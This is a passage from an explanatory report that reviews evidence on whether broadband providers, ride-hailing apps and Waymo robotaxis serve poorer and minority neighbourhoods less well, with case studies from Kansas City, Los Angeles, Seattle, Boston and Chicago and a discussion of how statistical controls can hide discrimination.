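"Group" is the type of area the address is in, such as lower-income or upper-income. The Markup used the fitted model to estimate how much the chance of a slow offer would differ between two groups with the same density, number of rivals and broadband take-up.

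| Comparison | Cities compared | Cities with a gap of five points or more | Cities with such a gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-income and upper-income areas | 38 | 35 (92%) | 26 (68%) |
| Areas with the fewest and the most white residents | 32 | 21 (66%) | 10 (31%) |
| Redlined and best-graded areas | 22 | 22 (100%) | 13 (59%) |

The income gap held up much better after adjustment than the racial gap. The Markup wrote that disparities remained after adjustment "in the vast majority of cities", but racial disparities remained in fewer than a third. In Milwaukee, Washington and Albuquerque, adjustment produced a racial gap in the opposite direction. The racial model also left out income, because The Markup tested income, race and mortgage grade separately. Some of the ten remaining racial gaps could therefore be income gaps.

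Density is also only a rough guide to cost, because it does not show whether a company can hang cable on poles or must bury it. On copper telephone lines, speed falls with distance from the exchange, and the model did not include that distance either. The factors it included predicted only a small part of the variation in who got slow offers.

The choice of companies limits the study further. AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink built much of their service on old telephone networks, and EarthLink rented lines from other providers. The Markup left out Comcast, which did not charge one price for different speeds, and Charter, whose speeds were all fast. A household with a slow AT&T line might have been able to buy fast cable service. The results are therefore good evidence of how telephone companies upgraded their networks, but weaker evidence of the best connection a household could get. The study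 also used advertised speeds, which tend to be higher than the speeds customers receive.

Consumer Reports' *Fight for Fair Internet*, which drew on 9,116 customer bills, found that many participants paid as much for a plan below 25 Mbps as others paid for 300 Mbps or more.

### Studies of where companies build

Older academic research found less evidence of discrimination. *The Supply Side of the Digital Divide* (Prieger, 2003) used national data on all types of broadband and found little sign of unequal availability by income or by the share of Black or Hispanic residents. According to *The Broadband Digital Divide and the Nexus of Race, Competition, and Quality* (Prieger and Hu, 2008), the 2003 analysis found that broadband was less likely to be available to Black and Hispanic people when it controlled only for location, but that evidence disappeared once it included demographic and socioeconomic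 factors.

These results and The Markup's can both be true, because Prieger looked at whether broadband had arrived at all. By that measure, a street with a slow connection can count the same as a street with a fast one. Companies could bring basic service to rich and poor areas alike and still upgrade the rich ones first.

Research on newer networks does find a link with income. Paul, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Divide*, collected plans from seven large providers in 30 cities and found that fibre was associated with higher-income block groups. Skinner, Levy and Burtch, in a study of 1930s mortgage maps and education, found that broadband access was generally lower in areas with lower grades on those maps, even though providers reported similar technology in each area. This suggests that the gap comes from price, quality or take-up.

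The strongest evidence against discrimination comes from the study mentioned earlier by George Ford and T. Randolph Beard. They wrote it for the Phoenix Center, a US think tank, while the FCC was preparing its digital discrimination rule. Beard and Ford (2022) used December 2020 data on about 128,000 metropolitan block groups. Before any adjustment, fibre was available to 40% of homes in block groups with median incomes below $25,000 and to 62% in those above $150,000. Fibre reached a larger share of homes where at least 90% of residents were Black or Hispanic (52%) than where fewer than 10% were (41%), probably in part because the first group of neighbourhoods was much denser.

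Beard and Ford then compared only block groups with similar costs, demand and fibre coverage in the surrounding county. The differences by race and income became small, and none was statistically significant, so chance could explain them. In this comparison, fibre availability was 66% in the poorest areas and 64% in the richest.

That last comparison used only 12% of the block groups in the two income bands, because few poor areas had a rich area to match. The matched poor areas were far from typical, with 66% fibre availability compared with 40% for poor areas in general. When Beard and Ford compared the poorest areas with those in the $50,000 to $75,000 band, they kept 68% of the sample. A gap of 3.6 percentage points remained, but it was not statistically significant.

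Combining all the providers also hides differences between them. If AT&T skips a neighbourhood and another company builds fibre there, the neighbourhood counts as served. Combining providers is sensible for measuring what residents can buy, but it is a poor test of whether AT&T discriminates.

### How a control can hide discrimination

Beard and Ford measured demand by combining education, computer ownership and the share of households that already had broadband. The Markup also controlled for broadband take-up. Both choices are reasonable because a company needs subscribers, but take-up depends partly on what the company has already built.

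Suppose a city has 100 mostly white neighbourhoods and 100 mostly Black ones, and building costs the same in all of them. A company upgrades 80 of the white neighbourhoods and 40 of the Black ones. Take-up is 50% in every upgraded neighbourhood and 30% in every other one. The racial gap in upgrades is 40 percentage points. But if a researcher compares only neighbourhoods with the same take-up, the gap disappears, because all the neighbourhoods at 50% have the upgrade and none of those at 30% do.

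These figures could have arisen in two ways. In the first, the company correctly forecast that only those 120 neighbourhoods would reach 50% take-up, and built in all of them. In the second, all 200 would have reached 50%, but the company was more willing to build where residents were white. Take-up stayed at 30% where it didn't build because few people wanted to pay for a slow connection. Controlling for take-up correctly explains the gap in the first case, but it hides discrimination in the second.

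Leaving out take-up risks the opposite error, mistaking a real difference in demand for discrimination. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, 2018) describes both errors in a study of 2.2 million police stops in New York.

In The Markup's models, take-up was the control that most often did the most to shrink the income and racial gaps, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Density had the largest effect on the racial gap in only 22% of city-provider combinations.

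Low take-up can also reflect barriers other than lack of interest. Free Press' *The Racial Digital Divide Persists* estimated that, judging by average incomes, 68% of Black households should have had home internet, but only 62% did. The campaign group suggested that providers' credit checks were one reason. If so, a company could reduce take-up through its own credit checks and then cite low take-up as a reason not to build.

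Controlling for competition has the same weakness. If every provider avoids a neighbourhood for the same bad reason, a regression will attribute its slow service to a lack of rivals. Prieger and Hu studied demand for DSL, which is broadband over telephone lines, in five Midwestern states where one company charged about $40 a month everywhere. Black and Hispanic households were less likely to subscribe even after adjustment for income, education and other characteristics, and weak competition was an important part of the gap for Black households. A researcher who controlled for competition and reported only the remaining gap would leave out part of the disadvantage residents experience.

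### Google Fiber in Kansas City

A company can gauge demand by asking residents to sign up before it builds, instead of forecasting demand from census data. Google did this in Kansas City, on the border between Kansas and Missouri, which it chose from more than 1,100 applicants for its first fibre network, with speeds of up to 1,000 Mbps. In July 2012 Google divided the area into 202 "fiberhoods" and gave residents six weeks to pre-register for $10 each. Google would connect a fiberhood, along with its schools and libraries, if enough homes pre-registered. The target ranged from 5% to 25% of homes, according to eSchool News' *Google Fiber could widen digital divide in Kansas City area* (2012).

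The rule did not mention income or race, but the early results followed both. Next TV's *Poor Areas Of K.C. May Miss Google Fiber's First Wave* reported that most of the eastern half of Kansas City, Missouri, had not qualified ten days before the deadline. Troost Avenue has long divided this poorer, mostly Black side of the city from the richer, whiter west.

Part of the problem was that Google measured demand by sign-ups, which residents had to complete online and pay for by card. Alizadeh, Helderop and Grubesic (2019) point out in *Google Fiber in Kansas City* that up to 70% of households in the poorer Missouri neighbourhoods had no internet at home, and some residents had no bank card. Sign-ups therefore partly measured who was already online.

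Google responded by sending about 60 employees to meetings and churches, and it lowered some of the targets. Community groups supplied prepaid cards for the $10 fee. In the Ivanhoe neighbourhood, staff of the residents' council spent two weeks contacting people, and a donor gave $500 to cover fees. By the deadline, 180 fiberhoods, or 89%, had qualified, according to Google Fiber's *Building 180 fiberhoods* (2012). KCUR's *Google’s Fiberhood Rally Results Are In, Now What?* (2012) reported that about 15 fiberhoods on the Missouri side, mostly east of Troost, had not qualified, and that three schools in those areas also missed out.

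In 2014 Google gave 21 neighbourhoods, which it called "fiberhoods", a second chance to qualify for Google Fiber, but this time residents had to order a service. Eight qualified. The 13 that failed included nine in central Kansas City, all on the East Side, according to Government Technology's *Two Google Fiber Chances Aren't Enough for Some Neighborhoods*. By then 95% of all fiberhoods had qualified, and Google said it had no plans for a third round.

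The finished network was more equal than the first sign-ups had suggested. Alizadeh and colleagues checked a random set of addresses on Google's website and found that coverage favoured neighbourhoods with younger, poorer and more minority residents. They credited the local campaign, and noted that the city had charged Google nothing for permits or for access to its poles and ducts. The sign-up rule could have left a much larger gap if community groups had not helped people meet it.

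Take-up remained very unequal. *Google Fiber struggles to close the digital divide*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by InvestSMART, reports two door-to-door surveys on opposite sides of Troost. In six low-income neighbourhoods to the east, 10% of residents subscribed to the fast service and another 5% used a slower one, which was free after a $300 installation fee. In five richer neighbourhoods to the west, 42% subscribed to the fast service and 11% used the slower one.

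Cost was the most common reason non-subscribers in the poorer areas gave, although only 21% named it. Others rarely used the internet or were content with their phones. Tenants also needed their landlords to agree to wire the building, and they could not take the free service with them if they moved.

With the illustrative costs used earlier, a fibre company would earn $50 per home passed at 42% take-up and lose $750 at 10%. Pre-registration had shown that enough people in the poorer areas would pay $10 to help bring fibre to their street, but not that they would pay $70 a month. Availability was good in Kansas City, Kansas, yet 34% of its households had no internet access in 2014 (Jost, 2015, *KCK*).

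According to Brookings, Google later tried to reach some of these households by offering free gigabit service in public housing. It began in 2016 with the West Bluff neighbourhood and planned to extend the offer to all its fibre cities.

Competition also brought faster service, but not evenly. MPR News' *Super fast Internet and a digital divide in Kansas City* (2015) reported that by early 2015 AT&T was selling gigabit connections in Kansas City and Time Warner had raised its speeds. Seven years later, The Markup found that AT&T still offered slow service to more than half of the addresses in the city's lower-income areas. Some of those homes could probably buy Google Fiber instead. One provider's network can therefore be fairly equal while another's in the same city is not, so a study's conclusion will depend on which provider it examines.

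### City and rural gaps since 2022

The Markup's survey is four years old, and AT&T said at the time that it would spend $48 billion on upgrades over the following two years. Speed tests provide more recent evidence. Kalamadi, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Stratifying the Digital Divide*, analysed about 170 million speed tests from 2021 to 2025 in six metropolitan regions of California and Texas. They trained a model to predict speeds and delays in each block group from nine characteristics of its residents. They then shuffled the values of one characteristic at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.

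Across whole regions, density was usually the best predictor. Kalamadi and colleagues then split the block groups into five bands by density. In the sparsest band, density was the best predictor in 56 of the 63 cases that had a reliable one, but in the other four bands it was the best in only three of 52. They concluded that income and race matter more than density in most urban neighbourhoods.

Their own figures suggest a more modest conclusion. The four denser bands had 360 combinations of region, year and measure, 90 in each band, and in 308 of them no characteristic passed the reliability tests. Density explains little about internet speeds once a neighbourhood is moderately dense, but in most cases income and race did not reliably explain them either.

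Where income mattered, neighbourhoods with higher incomes mostly had faster uploads, especially in Dallas and Houston, and this was still true in Houston in 2025. The results for race varied in direction. In some Texas cases, neighbourhoods with more white residents had slower downloads. In Los Angeles in 2025, block groups with an above-average Hispanic share averaged 376 Mbps, compared with 351 Mbps in the rest. Neighbourhoods with more Black residents had longer delays in Houston and San Antonio, but only in 2022 and 2023.

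These gaps are much smaller than the ones The Markup found in AT&T's offers. New fibre may have narrowed the difference, or fast cable may already have been available. Kalamadi and colleagues did not separate fibre from cable or fixed wireless (which sends the signal to an antenna at the home), so their results cannot show which technology helped. The tests also come only from people with a connection who chose to measure it, so they leave out households that turned down a slow or expensive offer.

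Basic availability is a bigger part of the problem in rural areas. Beard and Ford cite FCC data from early 2021 showing that at least one home could get broadband in 98.8% of urban census blocks but only 82.7% of rural ones. Mobile service partly makes up for missing fixed lines in rural areas, though differences by income persist, according to earlier research by Prieger summarised in *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026).

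Low density alone does not determine who gets fibre. The *NSF Broadband Research 2020 Report* (2021) notes that many rural areas with electric or telephone co-operatives may have faster and more affordable fibre than dense cities. A co-operative belongs to its customers, so it does not need the return that outside investors would demand.

Satellite internet is nominally available almost everywhere, so the question in rural areas is more about price. *A Nationwide Snapshot of Starlink Affordability* (2026) applies the same address-lookup method to Starlink's satellite service.

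### Data that would separate cost from discrimination

A better test would start by repeatedly collecting every provider's offers at the same addresses over several years. This would show which company upgraded first, whether a rival filled any gaps it left, and how long the slowest neighbourhoods waited. Tools for this already exist. *Robust and Extensible Measurement of Broadband Plans with BQT+* (2026) describes software that gathers plans by address, including low-cost ones, and uses it to study ten providers in ten places.

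Researchers would also need the real cost of building on each street, and a measure of demand that does not depend on the existing service. They could estimate demand from take-up at the same price in similar neighbourhoods that have already been upgraded. They would then use Jung's method to compare white and Black neighbourhoods with the same expected profit, without controlling for anything else. They would also check how large an unmeasured factor would have to be to change the result.

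The most direct evidence would be the forecasts companies made before they built, which would show whether they passed over neighbourhoods they expected to be profitable. Researchers could also compare the forecasts with later take-up. If take-up in Black neighbourhoods was regularly higher than the company had predicted, while its forecasts for white neighbourhoods were accurate, the forecasts would be biased.

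Even without the forecasts, results after construction could reveal a double standard. Suppose a company builds in white neighbourhoods when it expects at least 40% take-up but requires 45% in Black ones. At the costs given earlier, the white neighbourhoods that only just qualify will break even, while the Black neighbourhoods that only just qualify will earn $125 a home. The comparison has to use these marginal neighbourhoods, because average profits also depend on how many very profitable neighbourhoods each group contains. Usually only the company knows which neighbourhoods were marginal.

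## Ride-hailing: did apps serve neighbourhoods that taxis avoided?

Ride-hailing apps look much fairer when compared with the taxis they replaced than when judged against a standard of equal service. In a 2017 test in Los Angeles, Black passengers waited about a minute longer than white passengers for an Uber or Lyft, but more than ten minutes longer for a taxi. The gap in waiting times was therefore much smaller with the apps, though it had not disappeared.

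A broadband company decides once whether to build in a street, but in ride-hailing each driver can also turn down a request. Taxi passengers faced the same problem for decades. *Ridehail Revolution* (Brown, 2018), a doctoral study of Los Angeles, reports that many taxi drivers refused to serve poor or mostly non-white neighbourhoods because they feared for their safety or expected to drive back empty.

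### Where Lyft went in Los Angeles

Anne Brown obtained three months of Lyft's records, from September to November 2016, covering every journey that started or ended in Los Angeles County. There were over 6.3 million of them. In *The Equalizer* (Brown, 2019), a summary of her research, she reports that these trips reached census tracts where 99.8% of the county's people lived. After adjusting for density and other neighbourhood characteristics, she found no evidence that Lyft provided less service to areas with lower incomes or a particular racial majority.

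A tract can have some Lyft trips in three months and still have long waits, so how often people used Lyft is more informative than whether it reached a tract at all. Users in low-income and majority-Black neighbourhoods took more trips each than users elsewhere. Car ownership was the best predictor of trips per user, and a 10% increase in the share of households without a car was associated with a 7% increase in trips per user. Lyft seems to have been most useful to its customers where fewer people had a car.

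However, trips per user leaves out everyone who never used Lyft, and Brown also found that users lived disproportionately in high-income neighbourhoods. If 50 of the 1,000 people in a poorer neighbourhood take ten trips each, and 200 of the 1,000 in a richer one take four each, the poorer neighbourhood has more trips per user but fewer trips in total (500 compared with 800). Users in majority-Asian and majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods also took fewer trips. Brown suggests that some residents lacked smartphones or bank accounts, or already shared cars with people they knew.

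### The same journey by Lyft, Uber and taxi

To test how drivers treated individual passengers, Brown sent 18 students to request rides between two sites in central Los Angeles, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., between October and December 2017. The students were all aged 20 to 30, wore plain clothes and had passenger ratings of at least 4.5 out of 5. They made 1,704 requests: 646 to Lyft, 624 to Uber and 434 to taxi companies. They phoned for the taxis because 32 attempts to use a taxi app called Curb had found no cars.

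| Passengers | Average wait in minutes: Lyft | Uber | Taxi | Requests cancelled: Lyft | Uber | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.1 | 6.7 | 30.8 | 7% | 6% | 26% |
| Asian or Hispanic | 5.4 | 5.8 | 24.7 | 5% | 3% | 20% |
| White | 5.0 | 5.8 | 20.1 | 3% | 2% | 14% |

After Brown adjusted for rush hour and the taxi company, Black passengers still waited 64 seconds longer than white passengers for Lyft, 52 seconds longer for Uber and ten and a half minutes longer for a taxi. That extra wait for a taxi was longer than Black passengers' entire average wait for an Uber or Lyft.

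The gap in cancellation rates between Black and white passengers was about 12 percentage points for taxis and 4 for each app, a reduction of two-thirds. But the relative difference was larger on the apps, where drivers cancelled on Black passengers two to three times as often as on white ones, compared with slightly less than twice as often for taxis. The percentage-point gap is more useful for measuring how many people are left at the kerb, though the ratio may be a better measure of how far drivers discriminate. The ratios are less certain, since cancellations on the apps were rare and the difference on Lyft could be due to chance.

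When an app driver cancelled, the app assigned another driver 18 seconds later on average. Only four of the 1,270 app requests failed, while nearly 20% of taxi requests ended without a ride. Taxis were also more expensive, at an average of $11.99 before tips, compared with $7.78 for Uber and $6.53 for Lyft.

The test probably made taxi service look better than it usually was, because some drivers noticed the repeated journeys and waited nearby. The share of taxis that never turned up fell from 15% in October to about 6% in December. Both sites were central and beside a light-rail line, so the results are strong evidence of how drivers treated passengers there, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat passengers in an outlying district late at night.

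### Waiting times around Seattle

Hughes and MacKenzie (2016), in *Transportation network company wait times in Greater Seattle*, studied neighbourhoods instead of individuals. Over two months in 2015, they collected about a million of the waiting times that Uber's app shows before a customer requests a ride. Dense areas had the shortest waits, as the square root law predicts.

After adjustment for density, poorer areas had slightly shorter waits than richer ones, but income made little difference. Each extra $10,000 of average income went with a 2.3% longer wait, according to the University of Washington's *Uber service faster in low income Seattle neighborhoods, initial study finds* (2016). On a six-minute wait, that is about eight seconds, or about 43 seconds between neighbourhoods $50,000 apart. Areas with more minority residents had longer waits late at night and shorter ones during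 the day, so the average difference was close to zero.

That average may hide a real problem for someone who finishes work after the last bus. The displayed times are also only the app's forecasts, made before any driver has seen who is requesting the ride, so they can show whether cars were nearby but not whether drivers came.

Ride-hailing coverage of poor neighbourhoods was good in Los Angeles and Seattle, but results from other cities are mixed. Research reviewed in *Does ridesourcing respond to unplanned rail disruptions?* (Borowski, Soria and colleagues, 2022) found longer waits in Chicago's communities of colour and fewer pick-ups in New York's lower-income areas. In Atlanta, estimated waits for Uber were not significantly related to race or income.

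### How a name becomes a cancelled ride

MacKenzie also worked on two experiments that tested what drivers did once they knew something about the passenger. In *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (2016), Ge, Knittel and colleagues hired Black and white students to take set routes around Seattle in August and September 2015. The students made 581 trips using UberX (Uber's standard service), Lyft and Flywheel, an app for ordinary taxis.

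The apps showed Black and white students similar waiting times before they requested a ride. The actual wait for an UberX averaged 316 seconds for Black students and 240 for white ones, and the gap remained at around 30% after adjustment. There was no measurable gap in waits for Lyft or Flywheel. The students also hailed taxis downtown. The first empty taxi stopped nearly 60% of the time for white students and less than 20% of the time for Black ones, although this comparison rests on only 36 hails.

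Because Uber and Lyft differed, Ge and colleagues looked at when each app showed drivers the passenger's identity. A Lyft driver saw a name and photo with the request and could let it pass to another driver. An Uber driver saw the name only after accepting, so a driver who wanted to avoid Black passengers had to cancel. By then the passenger had lost time, and the replacement car was often further away.

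The researchers tested this explanation in Boston between November 2015 and March 2016. Each student requested rides from two accounts, one under a name commonly associated with Black Americans and one under a name associated with white Americans, so that differences between students would not affect the comparison. Among 911 requests, UberX drivers cancelled 10.1% of those under names associated with Black Americans and 4.9% of those under names associated with white Americans. There was no such gap on Lyft, but drivers there could decline a request because of the name before accepting it, and the data would not show this.

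For men using UberX, the extra cancellations were concentrated in areas with low population density, where the next car is likely to be furthest away. There, a name associated with Black Americans raised the cancellation rate by 15.7 percentage points, to more than three times the rate for white-sounding names.

The Boston cancellations did not lead to measurably longer waits, and the published version of the study, *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2020), repeats this finding. In the 2016 version, however, Ge and colleagues say they left 46 trips with an earlier cancellation out of the analysis of waits, although those trips were the most likely to show a delay.

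### Why many cancellations can cause little delay

Discrimination can be common while average waits hardly change. Suppose that 4% of drivers cancel on every Black passenger and the rest never do. One in 25 requests from Black passengers then goes to a driver who cancels, and one in 625 meets two such drivers in a row. If finding another car takes an extra two minutes, the average delay is 0.04 × 120 seconds, or about five seconds. In a sparse area where it takes an extra ten minutes, the average delay rises to about 24 seconds, but the passengers whose rides are cancelled wait the full ten minutes.

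Cobb, Mohan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a detailed simulation of Chicago in *Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination* (2024). At least 3% of drivers would have to discriminate to produce the cancellation gaps seen in earlier experiments, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ride hailing apps mitigate impact of racial discrimination*. But the apps found replacement drivers so quickly that the discrimination had almost no effect on differences in waiting time.

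In the simulation, Black residents still waited longer because of where they lived. People of Color in Tech (2024) reported that many live on Chicago's South Side, far from the downtown areas where drivers concentrate. The distance to the nearest car therefore seems to affect average waits there more than cancellations by drivers do.

This does not fully explain the Los Angeles results, because Brown's passengers all started from the same places. A 4-point gap in cancellations would cause a one-minute gap in average waits only if each extra cancellation added about 25 minutes, yet 99% of app rides arrived within 15 minutes. On Lyft, nearby drivers may have declined requests from Black passengers and left them to drivers further away. This cannot explain the gap on Uber, where drivers did not see a name before accepting. However, the Uber estimate is imprecise, and if the true gap is near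 the bottom of its range (11 seconds), cancellations alone could explain it.

### What happened when apps changed what drivers saw

Hiding a passenger's identity for longer helps only if drivers cannot act on it once they see it. Mejia and Parker (2020), in *When Transparency Fails*, studied a large ride-hailing company in Washington, DC, after it stopped showing the passenger's race and gender with the request. They varied names and profile pictures in a field experiment from early October to mid-November 2018, according to *New research finds racial bias in rideshare platforms* (2020).

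Bias at the request stage had disappeared, but the app still showed drivers the passenger's picture after they accepted, and drivers then discriminated by cancelling. *University Study Finding Persisting Racial Bias by Ridesharing Drivers*, in the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, reported that drivers cancelled on 8% of passengers from under-represented racial groups and 3% of white passengers. Drivers were less likely to cancel on non-white passengers at peak times, when pay was higher, which suggests that some drivers will set a prejudice aside if acting on it would lose them enough money.

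Uber and outside researchers tested a different approach with 10,800 drivers in Boston, Los Angeles and Seattle between September and November 2018 (Knittel, 2024, *Using information to curb racial discrimination*). One-third of the drivers saw the usual screen, which showed the passenger's rating but hid the name until the driver accepted. Another third saw the rating in larger type and a different colour. The rest saw the name from the start.

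In *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination*, Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues (2024) report that drivers using the usual screen cancelled more often when a passenger's name was more common among Black Americans. Showing the passenger's rating in a larger size eliminated this bias, but showing the name earlier made little difference. One plausible explanation is that some drivers were using race to guess whether a passenger would cause trouble, and relied on it less when the rating was easier to notice.

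The result is encouraging because the change costs little and the trial was much larger than the student experiments. But the trial measured cancellations over three months, and drivers might return to old habits once they get used to the larger type. The change also depends on fair ratings. Ge and colleagues found similar average ratings for Black and white passengers, but those ratings came only from drivers who had completed the trip.

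Drivers can refuse passengers because of their destination, as well as their name. Taxi dispatchers usually asked where the passenger was going, which let drivers avoid certain neighbourhoods. When Brown did her research, Uber and Lyft drivers learned the destination only after picking the passenger up. If an app shows the destination earlier, drivers may avoid bad fares more easily, but passengers going to unpopular neighbourhoods lose this protection from refusal.

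### Do higher fares per mile show biased pricing?

Even if drivers treat every passenger alike, the company's software could charge some neighbourhoods more. Pandey and Caliskan (2021) linked fares per mile in Chicago to the make-up of neighbourhoods, and later researchers have cited their study as evidence of price discrimination. Chicago is a useful place to study this because the city publishes data on individual ride-hailing trips, including the fare, distance and approximate start and end points.

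But fares per mile can differ between neighbourhoods even when everyone pays according to the same formula. Suppose every trip costs $3 plus $1.50 a mile. A two-mile trip costs $6, or $3 a mile, while a ten-mile trip costs $18, or $1.80 a mile. If four-fifths of trips from one neighbourhood are two miles long and the rest are ten, its trips average $2.76 a mile, while a neighbourhood with the reverse proportions averages $2.04. Residents of the first pay 35% more per mile on average. If the first neighbourhood is mostly Black and the second mostly white, the data will show a racial gap in fares per mile.

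Demand and driver supply add to the difference because ride-hailing apps raise fares when requests outnumber available cars. If ten people request a ride, the fare may stay at $6 where ten cars are idle but rise to $9 where only five are. The higher fare can persuade drivers to come, so banning the increase might keep fares low but leave some residents without a ride.

A correlation between fare per mile and race is not enough to show that a company's algorithm is biased. Researchers would need to compare trips of the same length and duration, requested at the same time, with a similar balance of passengers and cars.

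Adjusting for driver supply has the same problem as controlling for broadband take-up. If drivers avoid a neighbourhood because its residents are Black, the shortage of cars will push up fares there, even if the pricing software has no information about race. A study that adjusts for driver supply will hide this effect of the drivers' prejudice. Researchers should report the gap both with the adjustment, to test the pricing formula, and without it, to show more closely what residents experience.

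### Fares and earnings in Chicago since 2019

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, compared Chicago's ride-hailing fares with taxi fares. They trained a model on about 81 million ride-hailing trips from 2023, then used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost on an app. The estimated app fare was clearly lower than the taxi fare for about 15% of the trips and clearly higher for less than 1%. The comparison was inconclusive for the rest.

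The model explained only 70% of the variation in fares, and the comparison left out taxes, tolls and service fees. A more basic limitation is that the model uses taxi trips that took place, so it includes few from neighbourhoods that taxis avoided. Knowing that a taxi would have cost about the same is of little use to residents who could never get one.

Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, compared areas within the city. In 2019, passengers in central Chicago paid about $60 for each hour they spent in a car, which was 7% to 13% more than in the cheapest area. By 2023 the central figure was at least $95, and the gap with cheap areas such as the Far Southwest Side had grown to between 30% and 40%. (One of the study's captions gives much lower figures for the far south, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

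These results do not contradict a finding of higher fares per mile in poorer neighbourhoods, because trips with the same fare per hour can have different fares per mile. A ten-minute trip that costs $12 works out at $72 an hour whether it covers two miles in heavy traffic or four on a clear road, but the fare per mile is $6 in traffic and $3 on the clear road.

Low fares per hour help passengers only if drivers are willing to come. Dang and colleagues could not identify real drivers, so they linked trips close together in time and place and treated each chain as one person's working day. In 2023, a group of these simulated drivers who worked largely on the South Side and Far Southeast Side took in about $27 an hour, assuming a 15-minute wait for each trip. A group that focused on the airport took in about $46. Both figures are what passengers paid, before subtracting the company's share and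 the cost of the car.

The method tends to create drivers who stay in one area, because each next pick-up must be within a mile of the last drop-off. It also assumes equal waits everywhere. If drivers on the South Side wait longer between trips, the true gap in earnings is larger than the estimate. That gap would give drivers a good reason to work elsewhere, even if none of them cared who lived on the South Side.

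Even so, ride-hailing spread outwards. The central area's share of pick-ups fell from 30.5% in 2019 to 27.4% in 2023, while the shares of the South Side and Far Southeast Side rose. The Far Southwest Side's share rose from 1.3% to 2.0%, still the lowest in the city. The delay view predicts this shift, but after four years of growth some areas still had very few trips.

Borowski and colleagues examined whether ride-hailing increased near 28 serious, unplanned disruptions to Chicago's trains between November 2018 and October 2019. It increased more in areas with more white residents and in the richer north of the city. People in other areas may have been unable to find a car, or unwilling to pay for one. The trip records do not show which, but either way the apps were a less useful back-up for poorer communities of colour.

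### What changes when the driver is gone

Driverless cars benefit passengers whom drivers have treated unfairly. With no driver to see a passenger's photo and cancel, they remove the most direct form of discrimination in these experiments. They also remove the driver's incentive to take a longer route to raise the fare. In Boston, Ge and colleagues found that drivers took women about 5% further than men on the same journeys.

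The effect on average waits may be smaller. If the Chicago simulation is right, the apps already prevent most of the delay from cancellations by quickly finding another driver, and the remaining gap comes from how far people live from the nearest car. Removing the driver doesn't shorten that distance unless the company also changes where its cars wait.

Ride-hailing drivers use their own cars and can work near home, which may help to explain how Lyft reached almost every part of Los Angeles. With robotaxis, one company decides where idle cars wait. It can place them in districts that human drivers would avoid, but it can also draw a geofence that excludes those districts. A biased positioning rule would affect every car in the fleet, instead of the 3% or 4% of drivers who discriminate, but regulators could inspect one rule more easily than the private decisions of thousands of drivers.

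Price also remains a barrier. A company that saves on drivers' wages can charge lower fares but does not have to, and its software can still raise prices where cars are scarce.

Automatic card payment protects some passengers but excludes others. In Brown's test, two taxi drivers demanded cash in advance, both times from a Black man. When an app charges the passenger's card automatically, the driver doesn't have to worry about not being paid, and Brown considers this one reason why discrimination was lower on Uber and Lyft. But people without a bank card or smartphone cannot use such an app, even if the car has no driver. A robotaxi company could copy a bike-share scheme in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Brown notes people can join in person and use without a credit card or smartphone.

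## Robotaxis: do service areas spread beyond the first neighbourhoods?

Robotaxi service areas do spread, but not evenly. Waymo's area in Los Angeles grew by half within seven months of opening to the public. Its published size then stayed the same for 16 months, while the company expanded from four markets to 15. Poor neighbourhoods close to a city centre have often been in the service area from the first day. Poor neighbourhoods further out have mostly had to wait, and so have many rich suburbs.

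### Los Angeles since 2024

Waymo chose Los Angeles partly for its size. Waymo (2022) estimated that the area's ride-hailing market, the third largest in the United States, was worth $2 billion that year. Waymo took its first passengers there from a waiting list in March 2024, according to MyNewsLA's *Waymo Expands Into South Bay* (2026). That August the company added 16 square miles, including Playa Vista, parts of Chinatown and more of Westlake, a poor and crowded district beside downtown (Waymo, *We've expanded the LA service area*, 2024).

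When Waymo opened its app to everyone in Los Angeles in November 2024, the service area covered nearly 80 square miles. According to Waymo (2024), it included Santa Monica, Hollywood Boulevard and the University of Southern California. InsideEVs' *Anyone In Los Angeles Can Now Take A Waymo Driverless Taxi* listed Echo Park, Silver Lake, Ladera Heights and Brentwood among the places outside it.

In early 2025, Waymo extended its Los Angeles service area to SoFi Stadium in Inglewood and a shopping centre in Westchester, KTLA reported. Fox LA's *Waymo's driverless cars are coming to these LA neighborhoods this week* put the area at about 90 square miles just before the next extension, in June, which brought it to more than 120, according to Axios' *Waymo grows Bay Area and LA service zones*.

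More than a year later, in August 2026, Daily Trojan's *USC finds new trends in Waymo data* still gave the figure as 120. In late October, Waymo announced an extension down the coast to Torrance, part of nearly 250 square miles that it was adding across five markets. It did not say how much of that was in Los Angeles.

| Date | Square miles | Places inside or added | Places still outside |
|---|---|---|---|
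| November 2024 | Nearly 80 | Santa Monica, West Hollywood, downtown, USC | Echo Park, Silver Lake, East Hollywood, Ladera Heights, Brentwood, the main airport (LAX) |
| Early 2025 | About 90 | Parts of Inglewood and Westchester | Echo Park, Silver Lake, Ladera Heights, LAX |
| June 2025 | Over 120 | Echo Park, Silver Lake, Ladera Heights, Playa del Rey, all of Sunset Boulevard | San Fernando and San Gabriel valleys, Southeast Los Angeles, LAX |
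| October 2026 | Not published | Manhattan Beach, Redondo Beach, Torrance | LAX; none of the other areas in the row above was among the announced additions |

Service has not spread strictly from richer areas to poorer ones. Westlake got it before Brentwood, one of the wealthiest parts of the city, and part of Inglewood got it before Silver Lake. But the latest extension went to Manhattan Beach, one of the richest cities in the county. Neither MyNewsLA nor *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) mentions the poorer cities just inland, such as Hawthorne and Lawndale, but both give only a short list of place names, so parts of those cities may be included.

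The delay view would be weaker if robotaxi companies opened in new cities while poorer districts of their first cities remained unserved. Los Angeles shows some of this pattern. However, 16 months is short compared with the wait for broadband upgrades, and Waymo also left out rich parts of the San Fernando Valley.

### Are South and East Los Angeles excluded?

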